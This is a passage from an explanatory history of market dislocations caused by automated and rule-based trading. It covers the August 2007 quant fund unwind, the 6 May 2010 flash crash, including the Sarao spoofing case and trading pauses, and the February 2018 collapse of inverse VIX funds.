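The low volatility of 2006 was therefore a poor baseline. If the strategies' own trading had partly caused it, it would last only as long as they kept trading that way. A joint exit would then remove the calming trades and add many trades in the opposite direction. This is what Danielsson and Shin call endogenous risk, because the danger depends on what the funds themselves do. In a draft of a second paper on the losses, Khandani and Lo (2008) quote Rothman, an investment bank analyst, who blamed risk models that had not allowed for "quant managers/models becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

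It is hard to say how much of the calm the funds created. Khandani and Lo call the growth of these strategies only one potential explanation for a decade of declining volatility, and 2000 was unusually turbulent because technology shares collapsed. They add that volatility rose in the months around August 2007, as we would expect if capital that had been calming the market had left it. But the credit crisis during those months would have raised volatility anyway.

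They did take care to avoid a more obvious kind of contamination. Using data from 2007 to judge how unusual August was would have included the shock in the definition of normal. They used the 2006 standard deviation instead, which makes the three-day loss of 6.85% equal to

6.85 / (0.52 × √3) = 7.6 standard deviations.

The formula includes √3 because standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days, if the days are independent. The same loss is 9.9 standard deviations with the 1995 figure of 0.40%, 5.5 with the 2007 figure of 0.72%, and only 2.4 with the 2000 figure, which is bad but not astonishing. Using 2006 kept the shock itself out of the baseline but couldn't remove the effect of the strategies' earlier growth.

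The best-known remark about the episode came from David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, who said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns follow a normal distribution, the chance of a loss that large on a given day is less than 1 in 10^137. Salmon, in *One Question for David Viniar*, objected that such moves don't happen, and quoted the economist Brad DeLong's comment that the universe is too young to have produced even one move of 16 standard deviations.

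Goldman's measure of a standard deviation was probably wrong for that week. Khandani and Lo write that this could happen if extreme returns are far more common than the normal distribution implies, or if the standard deviation itself jumps from time to time. They consider it disingenuous to call a strategy successful except when 25-standard-deviation events occur. A fund that estimates volatility at a fifth of its true level will record a five-standard-deviation move as a 25-standard-deviation one.

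### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo's explanation begins with investments linked to risky US home loans, which lost a great deal of money during June and July. Some large multi-strategy hedge funds and banks trading for their own account held both these investments and market-neutral stock portfolios. The mortgage investments had become hard to sell, so a firm that needed cash would sell its stocks. Funds usually take several business days after the end of a month to finish valuing their portfolios, so 7 August may have been when some of them first faced July's losses.

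On this account, at least one such firm unwound a large stock portfolio within a day or two, which lowered the prices of stocks it had owned and raised the prices of stocks it had shorted. Every other fund lost money to the extent that its portfolio overlapped with that firm's. Many of them then cut their own positions on Wednesday and Thursday, voluntarily or because lenders required it, and pushed the same prices further in the same direction. The losses stopped when the unwinding was complete or when new buyers appeared. *WARNING* is one of several later papers that discuss this account, and I return to its conclusion below.

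*The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, a 2024 review, treats this kind of spiral as a branching process, in which each round of sales sets off another round R₀ times as large. R₀ rises with the similarity between portfolios and with how strongly funds react to losses. As with the feedback from portfolio insurance, the sales die out if R₀ is below 1, and otherwise continue until the funds have nothing left to sell or someone else intervenes.

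The calm in other markets on 7 and 8 August is good evidence that the sellers were market-neutral funds. The S&P 500 rose on both days, as did an index of shares outside the United States. If funds that mostly owned shares had been liquidating, their sales should have pushed these indexes down. When a market-neutral fund unwinds, it buys back about as much as it sells, so it can move hundreds of individual stocks and barely change the average. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) adds some support, citing conversations in which hedge fund managers said that the stocks such funds owned had fallen while those they had shorted had risen.

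Thursday is harder to interpret, because the S&P 500 fell by almost 3%. Khandani and Lo attribute part of the fall to ordinary share funds reducing their risk. But the French bank BNP Paribas had just stopped withdrawals from three funds with mortgage-related investments, and central banks were putting emergency cash into money markets, so investors had other reasons to sell.

The losses were also worst where these funds were most likely to trade. Khandani and Lo sorted the stocks into ten groups by company size and ran the test strategy in each. Over the three bad days, it lost 9.3% in the fourth-smallest group and 9.0% in the fifth-smallest, compared with 3.5% among the largest companies. Among the smallest, it gained 2.5%. Large funds can't easily trade the smallest stocks, and the strategy had never earned much from the largest. The pattern is uneven, since the strategy lost only 5.1%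 in the seventh-smallest group, but a general shock to the strategy would not obviously have spared the smallest companies.

Friday's reversal is the strongest evidence that the price moves were a temporary effect of the funds' own trading. If investors had learned something that made the funds' favourite stocks worth less, there would have been no reason for prices to recover most of their losses in a day. The recovery may have been incomplete because some buyers still suspected, as in Gennotte and Leland's model, that the sellers had bad news. The funds that had cut their positions also had less money to buy with on Friday.

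Khandani and Lo support the link to the mortgage crisis by comparing 2007 with August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its bonds and LTCM suffered losses that nearly destroyed it. The test strategy gained 0.96% on the day of the default and 1.04% on the day LTCM lost $550 million. They suggest that in 1998 fewer firms combined bond trading with market-neutral stock trading, and that the stock strategies held less money and used less leverage. The contrast is a little weaker than they imply, because the strategy lost 1.62% on 31 August 1998 and gained 6.59% the next day, but it had no run of losses then like the one in 2007.

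The losses are weak evidence about whether the funds' models were right, as a thought experiment shows. Suppose that several large funds buy US stocks whose identification numbers, known as CUSIPs, are odd and short those whose numbers are even, a rule unrelated to the companies' value. If one fund has to liquidate quickly, its trades push odd-numbered stocks down and even-numbered stocks up, so the other funds lose money. Someone who owns only stocks with prime numbers loses too, since almost all primes are odd. The size of the losses depends on how much the first fund liquidates and how quickly, not on the merits of the rule.

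Conversely, while money is flowing into the odd–even strategy, the funds' own trades make a worthless rule profitable. A fund that judges its model by recent returns could then mistake the gains for evidence that the model works, and the later losses for evidence that it has stopped working.

### Evidence from individual trades

Daily returns can't show when the selling began or in which stocks. Khandani and Lo addressed both questions in a second paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), using about 805 million trades in 1,500 US stocks between July and September 2007.

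Khandani and Lo built five portfolios from well-known factors. Three bought stocks that were cheap relative to the company's assets, earnings or cash flow, and two bought stocks with strong recent price gains or earnings growth. Each portfolio shorted the stocks at the opposite extreme. If funds were unwinding portfolios like these, stocks at both extremes should have changed hands unusually often. Khandani and Lo tested this by measuring how much of the variation in trading activity between stocks the factor rankings alone explained. The share rose above 10% in early August. It stayed above 5% in the last three months of their data, a level it had never reached before July.

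Heavy trading in the stocks a model ranked highest and lowest is better evidence that funds held similar positions than losses alone would be, because a model that had merely stopped working would not make other people trade those stocks. It doesn't identify the traders, though, and news about cheap companies in general could also cause heavy trading in them.

To date the selling, Khandani and Lo ran a faster version of the test strategy. It roughly imitated a market maker, buying the stocks that had fallen most in the previous five minutes and shorting those that had risen most, and it normally made a small profit. The results pointed to two separate unwinds. The first lasted from 10:45 to 11:30 on the morning of 1 August. The second began when the market opened on Monday 6 August and lasted until about 1 pm, with the heaviest losses among financial companies. The first paper had placed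 the start of the trouble a day late because the daily version had made money that Monday.

In their second paper, Khandani and Lo also estimated that the price impact of a trade of a given size rose by half between 2 July and 26 July. By their calculation, a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved prices as much as a $353,000 trade on 2 July. That comparison is more dramatic than the finding because it assumes that impact grows with the logarithm of trade size, so that very large trades move prices only slightly more than small ones. If impact grew with the square root of trade size instead, the same increase would make the $5,000 trade equivalent to one of about $11,000.

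### Did the market makers leave?

By 2007, many of the firms acting as market makers were themselves hedge funds, which had no duty to keep trading when prices moved against them. Khandani and Lo think that some of them withdrew, but they give different accounts of when. In the 2008 draft, they argue that it happened on Wednesday 8 August, when the imitation market maker's average loss per five-minute trade rose to 0.19%, from about 0.01% on Tuesday. Trading in factor-based stocks had been heavy all week, so it could not by itself explain the jump, but a loss of buyers would.

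The abstract of the published paper keeps the date of Wednesday 8 August, but its main text argues that market makers probably reduced their trading from Friday 10 August, when price impact rose sharply and stayed high for another week. A pullback on Wednesday would have helped to cause the worst two days of losses, but if market makers pulled back on Friday, they were reacting to losses that had already happened, and the funds' own sales must explain more of the damage.

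Those who stayed did well if they could wait. Someone who followed the daily strategy's signals at the close on 8 August lost 4.0% the next day, but was 8.2% ahead after five days, before trading costs. In the first seven months of 2007, the standard deviation of the strategy's five-day return had been only 0.69%. The strategy had no information about the unwind, but its rules turned the price changes the unwind had caused into signals to buy. *Trading with the Crowd* (2021) describes the same effect in a mathematical model, in which each trader uses the distortion created by all the traders' orders as a signal.

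### What remains unknown

Nobody outside the firms involved has established who sold first, or why. Khandani and Lo admit that several managers might simply have decided in early August to reduce their leverage, without realising how many others held the same stocks. In 2007 they wrote that some industry professionals already knew what had happened. In their second paper they thought instead that even those directly involved may not have understood what the rest of the market was doing.

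Evidence from fund holdings is mixed. *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* (2016) found that hedge funds' purchases overlapped unusually strongly in the quarter that ended in September 2007. Forced selling should have produced a similar overlap in the funds' sales, but none appeared. Quarterly holdings are a poor test of the forced-selling hypothesis, however, because they would not show that a fund had sold stocks on 8 August and bought them back a week later.

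Researchers nevertheless tend to accept the account. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) lists the unwind and the 1987 crash as standard examples of forced selling, citing Khandani and Lo. Lo was more guarded in *WARNING* (2010), which calls the explanation plausible but not purely quantitative.

The portfolios of cheap stocks had been losing value since the start of July, and Khandani and Lo believe that the unwinding continued until the end of 2007. Friday's reversal isn't evidence that this longer decline was a footprint, because it recovered only the losses of the crisis week. Companies with cheap stocks are often in financial difficulty, and a credit crisis is bad news for them. A temporary footprint and a real change in the market may therefore have affected many of the same stocks at the same time.

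The reversal also came too late to help a manager deciding what to do on the evening of Thursday, 9 August. Some of the other evidence was available by then, including the small moves in the indexes on Tuesday and Wednesday. Rothman published an analysis on Thursday that attributed the losses to funds reducing their leverage. Goldman Sachs reached a similar conclusion in a report that The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007) discussed the following week, though Goldman had an obvious interest in saying that the stocks it held were underpriced.

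But a manager who had the right explanation on Thursday still didn't know how much selling was left. The hypothetical fund had leverage of nearly 11, so another day like Wednesday or Thursday would have cost it about 15% of its remaining capital. The uncertainty continued after the rebound. On Monday 13 August, Goldman announced that it was bringing in outside investors and insisted that this was not a rescue. According to Euromoney's *Monday August 13*, market participants still feared afterwards that some very large fund was about to fail.

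## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. The fall began in the E-mini, an electronically traded future worth $50 times the S&P 500 index. Its price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. At the day's low, the Dow was down about 9%. Unlike in August 2007, regulators could afterwards look up the account behind every E-mini trade.

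The main official account, the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, came out on 30 September 2010. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, wrote it with staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. They traced the start of the fall to a single large order.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 pm

Prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about European government debt, and there were fewer buy orders than usual in the market. At 2:32 pm Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further losses. The CFTC-SEC report does not name the company, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that the press had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. Waddell & Reed said it had not meant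 to disrupt the market.

An automated programme handled the order, aiming each minute to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order sold. The company had placed an order at least as large within the previous year. That time, it combined manual trading with programmes that also took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with 20 minutes for the whole order on 6 May.

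The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very often and seldom hold a position for long. Long-term investors and arbitrageurs also bought. The arbitrageurs sold the matching shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that follows the S&P 500, and this spread the selling from futures to shares, as in 1987.

High-frequency traders soon bought about 3,300 more contracts than they sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold roughly 2,000 of these, while trading almost 140,000 contracts in total, or a third of the market's volume. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The CFTC-SEC report compared this rapid resale to a game of hot potato.

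By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to interrupt chains of stop orders, which become active when the price reaches a chosen level and can set one another off. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place until the exchange reopened the market with an auction. Prices steadied and began to rise. The programme had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 during the recovery.

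Many individual shares were still falling. When the ordinary buy orders for a share ran out, the next sell order could be filled at an absurdly low placeholder bid left by a market maker. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed its own trading in the share, but orders went to other venues. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Many of the orders came from small investors, including some who had set stop orders to limit their losses. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

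By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop. No news could easily explain why US companies should have been worth 5% less at 2:45 but not at 3:08, so nearly all of this fall was a temporary effect of trading. There is still disagreement about whose trades caused it and why they moved prices so far.

### A selling rule that responded to its own sales

Selling 9% of volume was supposed to be cautious. Benefits Canada's *Do We Really Need the Speed?* quotes an explanation, given at the time, that traders expect less market impact if they keep their sales to a single-digit percentage of volume. But volume can overstate how much other people are willing to buy and keep, because a contract can change hands many times without reaching anyone who wants to keep it. If the programme sells a contract to one high-frequency trader, who sells it to a second, who sells it to a third,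 volume is three contracts, but only one contract still needs a long-term owner. Under the 9% rule, all three trades allow the programme to sell more.

The economist Donald Marron pointed to this loop the day after the report came out, in Marron's *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). A toy version shows how strong it can be. Suppose other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract the programme sells causes k more to change hands in the next minute. For simplicity, the programme leaves its own sales out of its measure of volume. If its sales settle at a steady rate s, then

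s = 0.09 × (20,000 + k × s), so s = 0.09 × 20,000 / (1 − 0.09k).

| Extra contracts traded per contract sold (k) | Steady sales per minute | Time needed to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 42 minutes |
| 5 | 3,273 | 25 minutes |
| 10 | 18,000 | 14 minutes |

The times include the build-up from an initial 1,800 contracts a minute. With k at 10, the programme is selling about 9,400 contracts a minute when it completes the order, still well below the steady rate. The product 0.09k plays the same part as the 0.3 in the earlier illustration of a single fund. Once k passes 11.1, the product exceeds 1 and sales would keep growing until the order was complete. All these results hold with ordinary trading constant at 20,000 contracts a minute.

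Unlike the portfolio insurers of 1987, this programme did not respond to prices, but it could still speed up in a falling market because its own sales helped to raise the volume that set its pace. Excluding its own contracts from the volume count would have been easy, but would have removed only its direct contribution. Other traders' resales also added to volume, and market data don't identify which of those resales began with a contract from the programme.

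The change in volume seems to have mattered a great deal. According to a 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues, volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. Together with the day's total of 5.1 million contracts, this implies that at most about 8,000 contracts a minute had been trading beforehand. At that pace, 9% of volume is around 700 contracts a minute, and the order would have taken nearly two hours. The programme averaged 3,750 a minute. It's unclear how much of the extra volume it caused, because nervous investors would have traded more anyway. Researchers use self-excitation models to estimate something like k from the timing of market activity.

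The sale was too small to explain the fall by itself. The formula that Kyle and Obizhaeva applied to the 1987 crash predicts a drop of only 0.61% for the flash crash, but the actual drop was 5.12%. They suspect that the speed of the sale explains much of the difference, because they estimate that sales this large should happen several times a year, usually more slowly and without a crash. The company's five-hour sale fits this explanation, but it is only one comparison, and the market may have been calmer on the day of that sale.

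### What fast traders and market makers did

The CFTC gave a group of economists access to confidential trading records, and the CFTC-SEC report drew on their early results. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every regular-hours trade in the June E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May 2010, including the accounts on both sides. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

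Kirilenko and colleagues first identified the intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any one time. An account qualified if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, usually finished the day with a position worth no more than 5% of its trading, and stayed close to that position during the day. They called the 16 most active accounts "High Frequency Traders" and the others, nearly 200, "Market Makers". They made this selection without using data from 6 May, so an intermediary that stopped behaving as usual during the crash stayed in the sample, and the crash could not affect the baseline for judging it.

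The intermediaries had little capacity. Over the four days, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, the market makers never more than 1,500, and the two groups together never more than 6,000. While prices were falling on 6 May, accounts building up short positions for the day sold about 34,000 more contracts than accounts building up long positions bought. A mixed group of "Opportunistic Traders" bought most of the difference. Many were probably arbitrageurs, who could take on larger positions because they were selling shares at the same time.

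To see whether the intermediaries changed their behaviour, the researchers compared each group's second-by-second changes in holdings with price changes in the same second and the previous 20. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy in seconds when the price rose and sell when it fell. Market makers did the reverse, which is the traditional way to provide liquidity. The high-frequency traders' pattern showed almost no significant change during the fall on 6 May, but the market makers' pattern changed during both the fall and the recovery.

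Even if high-frequency traders behave as usual, they can do more harm in a weaker market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold 2,000 contracts, a small fraction of the buy orders that had been waiting that morning but nearly twice as many as remained at 2:45:28. They also tended to trade just ahead of price changes. On the ordinary days they made 34% of the purchases in which a buyer accepted a seller's posted price, but 58% of the last hundred or so contracts bought this way before that price went up. A habit of selling just before the price drops could make little difference on a calm day but speed up a crash.

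In their 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders. They are more cautious in the published paper, where they say that the traders' selling coincided with further price falls, and that the comparison cannot establish causes because prices and holdings affect each other. The falling phase also lasted only about 800 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change in high-frequency traders' behaviour, though it was sensitive enough to detect one among the market makers.

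Other researchers may never be able to check these results. The CFTC stopped giving academics access to the data after the first version appeared, and Kirilenko and colleagues say in the draft that they doubt anyone will independently confirm the findings.

### Broken links between markets

In the CFTC-SEC account, arbitrageurs mainly spread the selling from the E-mini to shares. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* argues that the greater damage came when this arbitrage stopped. As long as arbitrageurs link the markets, a seller of E-minis also has access to buyers of SPY and of the underlying shares. If they stop, the seller has only the buyers in the E-mini market, and the same order lowers the price much further.

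In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen reports that prices for the same shares on different exchanges diverged shortly before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. At the widest point, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY, which tracks the same index. Arbitrageurs normally close far smaller gaps. The large seller sold most of its contracts in the minutes after the E-mini and SPY prices diverged, and Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that selling then cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2–6% of the order's value.

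Nanex, a market data company, had argued that the seller only posted its own offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which would put less pressure on prices than selling at the prices buyers were offering. Menkveld and Yueshen used the seller's individual trades and found that about half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation fits the timing and helps to explain why a sale of moderate size did so much damage. But the timing also fits a different sequence, in which heavy selling made prices so unstable that arbitrageurs withdrew, and the gap between markets was an early symptom of the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, and Yueshen writes that the true cause is still unknown. Their explanation is compatible with one based on the selling programme, because a programme that speeds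 up is more dangerous when one group of buyers has just disappeared.

### Order-flow toxicity

A third group of researchers, David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara, looked for warning signs in the balance of buying and selling. Their measure, VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading), is meant to detect "toxic" order flow, in which market makers keep trading with people who know more than they do. Market makers lose money on such trades, so they may stop offering to buy and sell.

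VPIN divides trading into buckets that each contain the same number of contracts, V, and estimates how many contracts in each bucket came from eager buyers (B) and how many from eager sellers (S). Over n buckets, the measure is

VPIN = (|B₁ − S₁| + … + |Bₙ − Sₙ|) / (n × V).

If three buckets of 1,000 contracts split 700–300, 600–400 and 800–200, the imbalances are 400, 200 and 600, and VPIN is 1,200 / 3,000 = 0.4. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara reported abnormally high VPIN in the hours before the flash crash and suggested that regulators could use it as an early warning.

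The economists Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this. In their calculations, VPIN reached its record high after the crash, and it predicted volatility poorly once they controlled for trading activity. Part of the disagreement is over how to classify trades as initiated by buyers or sellers. The standard version of VPIN infers this from price changes, which builds some of the recent price movement into the measure, so a high value may partly reflect a fall that has already begun.

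Even a reliable VPIN would not have identified the reason for the selling. According to the CFTC and SEC, the large seller was hedging and had no special information about share values, but its sales would have raised VPIN as much as an informed trader's. Traders in the E-mini could see the price and size of each trade but not who was behind it, so they could easily have mistaken the hedging for informed selling, as investors do in Gennotte and Leland's model of the 1987 crash.

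### The Sarao case

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to the CFTC, one of his programs maintained sell orders worth $170–200 million on 6 May 2010, moving them with the price so that they stayed just out of buyers' reach. The authorities alleged that these orders contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

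Sarao's guilt is a separate question from whether he caused the crash, and his orders alone are very unlikely to have caused it. He switched his programme off at about 2:40 pm, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. His orders may still have added to the pressure on a weak market. Large sell orders waiting in the market can discourage buyers and lower the price without a single trade, because other traders' programmes use those orders as data.

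The detailed work by Kirilenko and colleagues can't settle the matter because their data contain only completed trades, and a successful spoofer's orders never become trades. While Sarao was still fighting extradition, WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* examined a new attempt to identify the cause and concluded there were still only theories.

The best-supported explanation combines several of these causes. A large order arrived in a market with few buyers, the selling rule sold faster as trading volume rose, and intermediaries reached the small positions at which they normally stop buying. Arbitrageurs then stopped connecting the E-mini to other buyers. It is unknown how much each cause contributed, and the crash might not have happened if any one of them had been missing.

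### Do trading pauses help?

The E-mini started to recover as soon as the five-second pause ended. A likely reason is that buyers had time to place orders and could then trade together in the reopening auction, instead of each buying alone in a falling market. The pause can't have worked by slowing the selling programme, which measured volume over a whole minute and went on to sell another 40,000 contracts. In their 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses with coordinated reopenings.

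One recovery is limited evidence that the safeguard works, because it operates only after an extreme move, when bargain hunters may be about to arrive anyway. But Accenture's fall to one cent shows the weakness of slowing trading on only one exchange. When the New York Stock Exchange did this, sellers' orders moved to venues with even fewer buyers.

US regulators responded by introducing trading pauses for individual shares that applied on all exchanges at once. They later replaced these with a system called limit up–limit down, which prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The band moves with recent trades, so it restrains a sudden drop much more than a steady one.

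The first severe test came on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. The system halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, and most of the halts were in funds. Arbitrageurs can keep a fund's price in line with its holdings only if they know what the holdings are worth and can trade them. Many stayed out because some shares were halted or had not yet opened, and trading in the funds themselves kept stopping and starting. About a fifth of exchange-traded products fell by 20% or more that day, compared with about one in twenty ordinary company shares. Some halts also interrupted trading while prices were recovering.

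The price bands prevented a repeat of the one-cent trades of 2010, and the disorder was largely over within about an hour. But pausing hundreds of related securities separately caused the problem that Menkveld and Yueshen describe, because it broke the links through which buyers in one market support prices in another. Pausing a single futures contract is much simpler.

China's experience in January 2016 suggests that a pause in trading can also encourage the selling it is meant to stop. From 4 January, a fall of 5% in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies halted the whole share market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed it for the rest of the day. The index reached both limits on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening and reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed, so the market closed for the day less than half an hour after it had opened.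 Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

An investor who must sell today has good reason to hurry if the market may soon close until tomorrow. As prices approach the limit that triggers the closure, more people hurry, and their sales bring the limit closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, presents a model in which such a rule makes prices more volatile and so more likely to reach the limit. The Chinese limits were particularly likely to have this effect because they were so close together, whereas the equivalent US limits are 7%, 13% and 20%. The E-mini's pause gave sellers hardly any reason to rush, since it lasted only five seconds and few of them would have expected it.

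Investors had other reasons to sell that week. China's currency was weakening, manufacturing data were poor, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 11 January, with the rule gone, the CSI 300 again fell about 5%, but trading continued and the loss did not reach 7%. Prices fell much further over the rest of the month. The rule therefore can't have been the main cause of the decline, though it probably brought some of the selling forward.

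## Volatility funds and the VIX jumps of February 2018 and August 2024

Portfolio insurers in 1987 and the large E-mini seller in 2010 followed mechanical rules, but other traders had to guess the size of their orders. Some funds that bet on stock market volatility publish their trading rule and the value of their assets, so anyone can estimate in the afternoon what they will have to trade that evening. The two main funds betting on low volatility still lost about 96% of their value on 5 February 2018.

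### Funds that promise a multiple

The VIX is an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to fluctuate over the next 30 days. The exchange company Cboe calculates it from the prices of S&P 500 options, which cost more when investors expect bigger moves. The VIX is an annualised percentage, so dividing it by 16, roughly the square root of the number of trading days in a year, gives the typical daily move it implies. A VIX of 32 implies moves of about 2% a day.

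Investors can't buy the VIX itself, but they can trade VIX futures, which pay out according to its level on a set date. Since 2009 they have also been able to buy funds that hold these futures. In *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, Bank of England economist Maizels (2018) reports that by January 2018 around 80% of the funds' exposure to volatility was in products designed to return a fixed multiple of the futures' daily return. If futures rise 5% in a day, a double fund should gain 10% and an inverse fund should lose 5%.

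To keep such a promise, a fund has to adjust its position every evening. Let A be its assets at the start of the day, L its multiple and r the futures' return that day. The fund starts with futures worth LA. By evening they are worth LA(1 + r), and the fund's assets are A(1 + Lr). For the next day it needs futures worth L times its new assets, so it must trade

LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = A × L × (L − 1) × r.

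An ordinary fund has L = 1, so the formula gives zero. L × (L − 1) is 2 for both a double fund (L = 2) and an inverse fund (L = −1), so both buy after a rise and sell after a fall. With $2 billion of assets, each has to buy $1.6 billion of futures after a 40% rise.

| $ billion | Inverse fund | Double fund |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at the start | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Futures position at the start | −2.0 | +4.0 |
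| Futures position after a 40% rise | −2.8 | +5.6 |
| Assets after the rise | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Position needed for the next day | −1.2 | +7.2 |
| Futures to buy | 1.6 | 1.6 |

When futures rise, the inverse fund's losses leave its short position too big for its assets, and the double fund's gains leave its long position too small. Both funds therefore have to buy futures, even if their positions cancel out. Todorov (2021), in *Passive Funds Affect Prices*, calculated that VIX funds had a net position close to zero at the start of February 2018. Yet a 10% rise in futures would have forced them to buy an amount equal to 13.3% of the market in the two nearest contracts. Such buying raises the futures price, which increases r and therefore the amount the funds have to buy.

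### 5 February 2018

The two main inverse funds, known by their tickers XIV and SVXY, had $4.1 billion between them (Roy, 2018, *Historic Vol Spike Rattles 2 Inverse VIX ETPs*). XIV was legally a debt of Credit Suisse, but the bank covered its obligations by trading futures, which produced the same orders as a fund that held the futures itself.

The S&P 500 fell 4.1% that Monday. At 3:30 pm Eastern time the March VIX future was up only 10.9%. Around then, other traders began buying in anticipation of the funds' orders, according to *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. By 4 pm the calculated value of XIV was $72.59, 37% below Friday's $115.55. The 4 pm figure comes from *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), a ruling in which the Second Circuit appeals court took the account of investors suing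 the bank as true to decide whether their case could continue. XIV had up to $1.9 billion of notes outstanding, so it was close to the example in the table.

The funds had to adjust their positions before 4:15, when they set their official values. At 4:08, almost 116,000 contracts traded in one minute, about a quarter of the market. The March future was up 95% by 4:10. Over the day, the mix of futures that the funds followed rose 96%, which left XIV worth $4.22 and SVXY $3.96. Maizels reports estimates that fund issuers needed to buy 120,000–250,000 contracts, or 55–110% of average daily volume in January.

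The earlier single-fund example gives a rough estimate of the feedback. Suppose futures would have risen 37% without the funds' orders, and that for each percentage point of the total rise, the funds' buying added g points. The total rise would be 37 / (1 − g), so a 96% rise requires a g of about 0.61. If the funds had been half the size, g would have been about 0.31 and futures would have risen 53%. This estimate is crude because part of the 37% already came from people buying ahead of the funds, and some of the later buyers may have had other reasons to buy.

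Todorov estimated the funds' effect on VIX futures by using option prices to calculate what the futures should have cost. VIX funds did not trade options, so their orders did not affect those prices directly. On average, the nearest future cost 0.61 points more than options implied, and the gap widened when the funds bought. The option-implied price also predicted the VIX at expiry better than the futures price did, which suggests that the funds' buying pushed futures away from a sensible forecast. On 5 February the gap exceeded 20 points, but this probably overstates the funds' effect. The VIX itself rose only 20 points that day, from 17.31 to 37.32, so the estimate leaves almost none of the rise to be explained by the fall in shares.

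It is less clear whether the funds also pushed down shares. The BIS found that VIX futures turned shortly before the E-mini did, and suggested that dealers who sold VIX futures to the funds protected themselves by selling E-minis. Maizels's market contacts thought such spillovers were usually small. The funds did their heaviest buying after the stock market had closed, which limits their possible effect on that day's share prices. An effect was still possible in the last half hour of trading, when traders were already buying ahead of the funds.

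### Why a public rule surprised people

The formula's inputs were public, and *Complex short Vix products draw fire as vol plumbs lows* had warned before the crash that large percentage jumps are easier when volatility is low. A five-point rise is 25% if the VIX starts at 20 but 50% if it starts at 10, and the formula depends on the percentage. In 2017 the VIX had fallen as low as 8.56. XIV's issuer had even warned in the prospectus that the product's long-term expected value was zero.

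Holders had instead seen large gains. According to Maizels, betting on falling volatility from 2013 to 2017 would have multiplied an investor's money about eightfold. The formula also gives only the size of an order, whose effect on prices depends on how many other people are ready to sell. In XIV's prospectus, Credit Suisse acknowledged that its hedging might move the futures index but said it had no reason to expect a material effect. The investors who sued allege that this hedging had already squeezed the market in 2011, 2015 and 2016. A peer-reviewed study by Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen, summarised in CFA Institute's *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products*, recommends publishing each issuer's share of the market so that investors can see this concentration build.

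Prices on the day were misleading too. XIV and SVXY had the same multiple and tracked the same futures, yet at the 4 pm close XIV was down 14% and SVXY 32%. Between 4:09 and 5:09, XIV's published value stayed around $24–27, although its true value soon fell to just over $4. The SEC (2021) found that the index behind it had an undisclosed "Auto Hold" feature, a quality check that repeated the last value if a new one moved too far. The real move was so extreme that the check flagged it as a possible error. The investors allege that people bought more than $700 million of XIV during that hour.

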